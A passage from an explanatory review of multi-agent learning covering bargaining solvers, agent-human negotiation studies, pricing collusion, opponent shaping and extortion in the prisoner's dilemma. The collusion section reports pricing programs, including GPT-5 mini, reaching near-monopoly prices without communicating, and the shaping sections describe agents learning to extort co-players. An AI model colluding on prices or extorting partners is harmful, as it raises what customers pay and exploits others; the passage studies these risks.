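Other solvers use the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. This favours deals that are good for all the players. Suppose two players who would otherwise get nothing can choose between a deal worth 9 and 3 points and one worth 6 and 5. The solution is the second deal because its product is higher (30 against 27), even though its total is lower (11 against 12).

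In Colored Trails, a three-player trading game, Li and colleagues measured how far the results were from outcomes where no player could gain without another losing. Solvers based on bargaining took five of the top six places.

### Negotiating with people

Li and colleagues then had people negotiate with their agents in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own value for each item, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each player. They take turns making proposals, up to ten in all, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

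The researchers trained 112 agents with PSRO, varying the solver, the training objective and the way the finished agent played. They added one agent trained by ordinary self-play, ran a tournament among all 113 and picked five for the study. Of the 346 participants, 217 negotiated with other people and 129 negotiated once with each of the five agents. Participants received $0.10 per point.

People reached a deal in 482 of 483 games with each other and 526 of 547 games with agents. The average scores were:

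| Partner | Person's score | Agent's score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 6.93 |
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

The two competitive agents played the mixtures over their own policies that training produced. During the game, the cooperative and fair agents updated their beliefs about the person's policy and private values, then searched for a good response. They produced higher joint scores than the competitive agents and scored slightly higher themselves, although the 95% intervals for the agents' own scores overlap.

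The cooperative and fair agents had also trained to maximise the product of the two scores, while the competitive ones had not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. Testing each trained population with both ways of playing would separate that effect from the effect of training.

The self-play agent earned the most from people, but its aggressive bargaining worked less well against another self-play agent. Against the cooperative agent, the self-play agent averaged 7.05 and a copy of the cooperative agent averaged 6.67. Against the self-play agent, the cooperative agent averaged 5.63 and a second self-play agent averaged 4.85. As in Chicken, bargaining aggressively is the better choice only when the partner yields.

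### Collusion between pricing programs

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. If two competing firms both keep their prices high, they gain and their customers lose. In earlier experiments, pairs of pricing programs learned to do this without communicating, but only after about 1.5 million rounds of training together.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether collusion can arise more quickly between programs that haven't trained together. Each strategy is a pretrained policy plus a rule for updating it during play. They simulated matches between these strategies and looked for equilibria in the resulting payoff matrix. Their collusion index is 0% when firms earn competitive profits and 100% when they earn monopoly profits.

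They sorted the policies pretrained with Q-learning into three groups:

- **Less colluding** policies had earned low profits with their training partners.
- **Colluding** policies had earned high profits with those partners, but a best response could exploit them.
- **Robust colluding** policies had earned high profits with their partners and also did well against a best response.

They combined these groups with fast, medium and slow learning rates, and added a policy that started from random values. Matches lasted 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if firms change prices every 15 minutes.

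When both firms had costs of 1, one equilibrium was for both to use a colluding policy with fast learning, and the index reached about 70%. In another, which mixed colluding and robust policies, it was about 50%. So collusion can be a rational choice even between programs that meet for the first time. These are restricted equilibria, however, and a strategy outside the ten tested might undercut them.

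Colluding policies did better with a high learning rate, which let them react before a rival had exploited them for long. A low rate suited robust policies, because large updates could spoil a policy that already worked.

Several changes made collusion weaker:

- When the programs started with pessimistic estimates of future profits, robust policies became more attractive and the index fell.
- When both firms' costs fell to 0.8, undercutting became more profitable and the firms colluded less.
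- When only one firm's costs fell to 0.8, collusion did not last. An earlier study had found an index of 75.9% with even more unequal costs, but its two programs used identical learning settings.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini in 50-round matches with four possible prices. With no history of play and no advice on strategy, it charged the competitive price unless the match began with high prices. Two other versions of the model were each in equilibrium with a copy of themselves, at profits close to full collusion. One of these, which had a history of games against tit-for-tat and instructions to predict its rival and respond, could sometimes raise prices again after a long period of competition. Newer models may behave differently, but the result shows that a model's earlier experience can determine whether it colludes.

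Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation through the threat of retaliation, but Luo and colleagues found no credible threats (punishments that would be rational to carry out) between their pretrained policies. A regulator who looks only for such threats could therefore miss collusion. The pace of learning may be a better sign of prior coordination, because pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% on the index with little or no updating.

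### Learning to shape a co-player

A player facing a learner can also try to influence what it learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this called LOLA. Suppose each player's policy is a single number, θ<sub>1</sub> or θ<sub>2</sub>, and *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are their expected payoffs. An ordinary or *naive* learner changes θ<sub>1</sub> in the direction that raises *V*<sub>1</sub>, as if the other player's policy were fixed. LOLA assumes that the other player is about to take a naive learning step of its own, and changes θ<sub>1</sub> by

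δ ∂*V*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> + δη (∂*V*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>)(∂²*V*<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>∂θ<sub>2</sub>),

where δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The first term is the naive step. In the second, ∂*V*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> measures how much player 1 gains if player 2's policy changes, and the last factor measures how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who rewards cooperation gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate, and the second term favours such policies.

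In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners learned to defect, while two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat. In repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game, two LOLA learners converged to the equilibrium.

LOLA assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also looks only one step ahead, and it needs the other player's policy or an estimate of it.

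Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid these problems by treating a series of episodes as one larger game. Each move in the larger game chooses a policy for the next episode, and the score is the total over all the episodes. An ordinary learning algorithm can then discover how its choices affect a co-player's learning, without a model of how the co-player learns. The method, M-FOS, learned to extort naive learners and to cooperate with a copy of itself.

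### How extortion works

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. With the payoffs above, one such strategy sets its chance of cooperating according to the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 0.3 |
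| Both defected | 0 |

In a long match, the extortioner's average payoff is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. If the partner always defects, both average 0. If the partner always cooperates, it averages 0.43, the most it can get, and the extortioner averages 1.29, more than the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. A partner that learns to maximise its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more.

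According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once a naive learner was cooperating consistently, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the learner's behaviour swung back and forth in response.

### Cooperation through inference

Weis and colleagues found that the threat of extortion can lead to cooperation. In half of the training episodes, their agents faced opponents with random rules, which they learned to identify during play. In the other half, each agent faced another learning agent, and pairs of learning agents came to cooperate.

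The agents learned to defect on each other instead if they trained without the opponents that had random rules, because they then had no reason to learn to identify and adapt to a co-player. They also learned to defect if they were told at the start whom they faced and so didn't have to infer it. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents having to learn about their co-players during play.

The researchers examined the process in three steps:

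1. They trained an adaptive agent against only the opponents with random rules.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent could be steered into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to the networks' weights.

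The third step was unreliable with A2C, a standard learning algorithm. Pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The full training mixture led to cooperation with both A2C and the researchers' own method.

The second step shows a risk of deploying an adaptive policy with fixed weights, which can respond within a match but can't learn across matches that a particular partner is exploiting it. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 points per round against the frozen policy, close to the 1.29 in the example above.

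### When to refuse

An adaptive player can protect itself by sometimes refusing a response that would earn more in the short run. Suppose the extortioner in the example will switch to fair cooperation if its partner holds out. Over *T* rounds, giving in earns the partner about 3*T*/7 points. Defecting for *n* rounds until the extortioner relents, then cooperating fairly, earns about *T* − *n*. Holding out is therefore better if the extortioner relents within the first 4/7 of the match, or about 57 rounds out of 100. If the extortioner never changes, holding out earns less than giving in.

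The player therefore needs to know whether its partner is learning, and may have to refuse for a while to find out. It can cap its losses during this test relative to its maximin payoff, which is 0 per round in this game. Measuring losses against an equilibrium payoff would be less useful, because the player can't guarantee that payoff on its own.

Limiting a player's own losses cannot prevent collusion, because colluding players earn more than they would by competing. Researchers who test adaptive policies in markets should therefore also measure what customers pay, and test each policy against unfamiliar rivals as well as its training partners. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to keep prices high will look like a successful cooperator.
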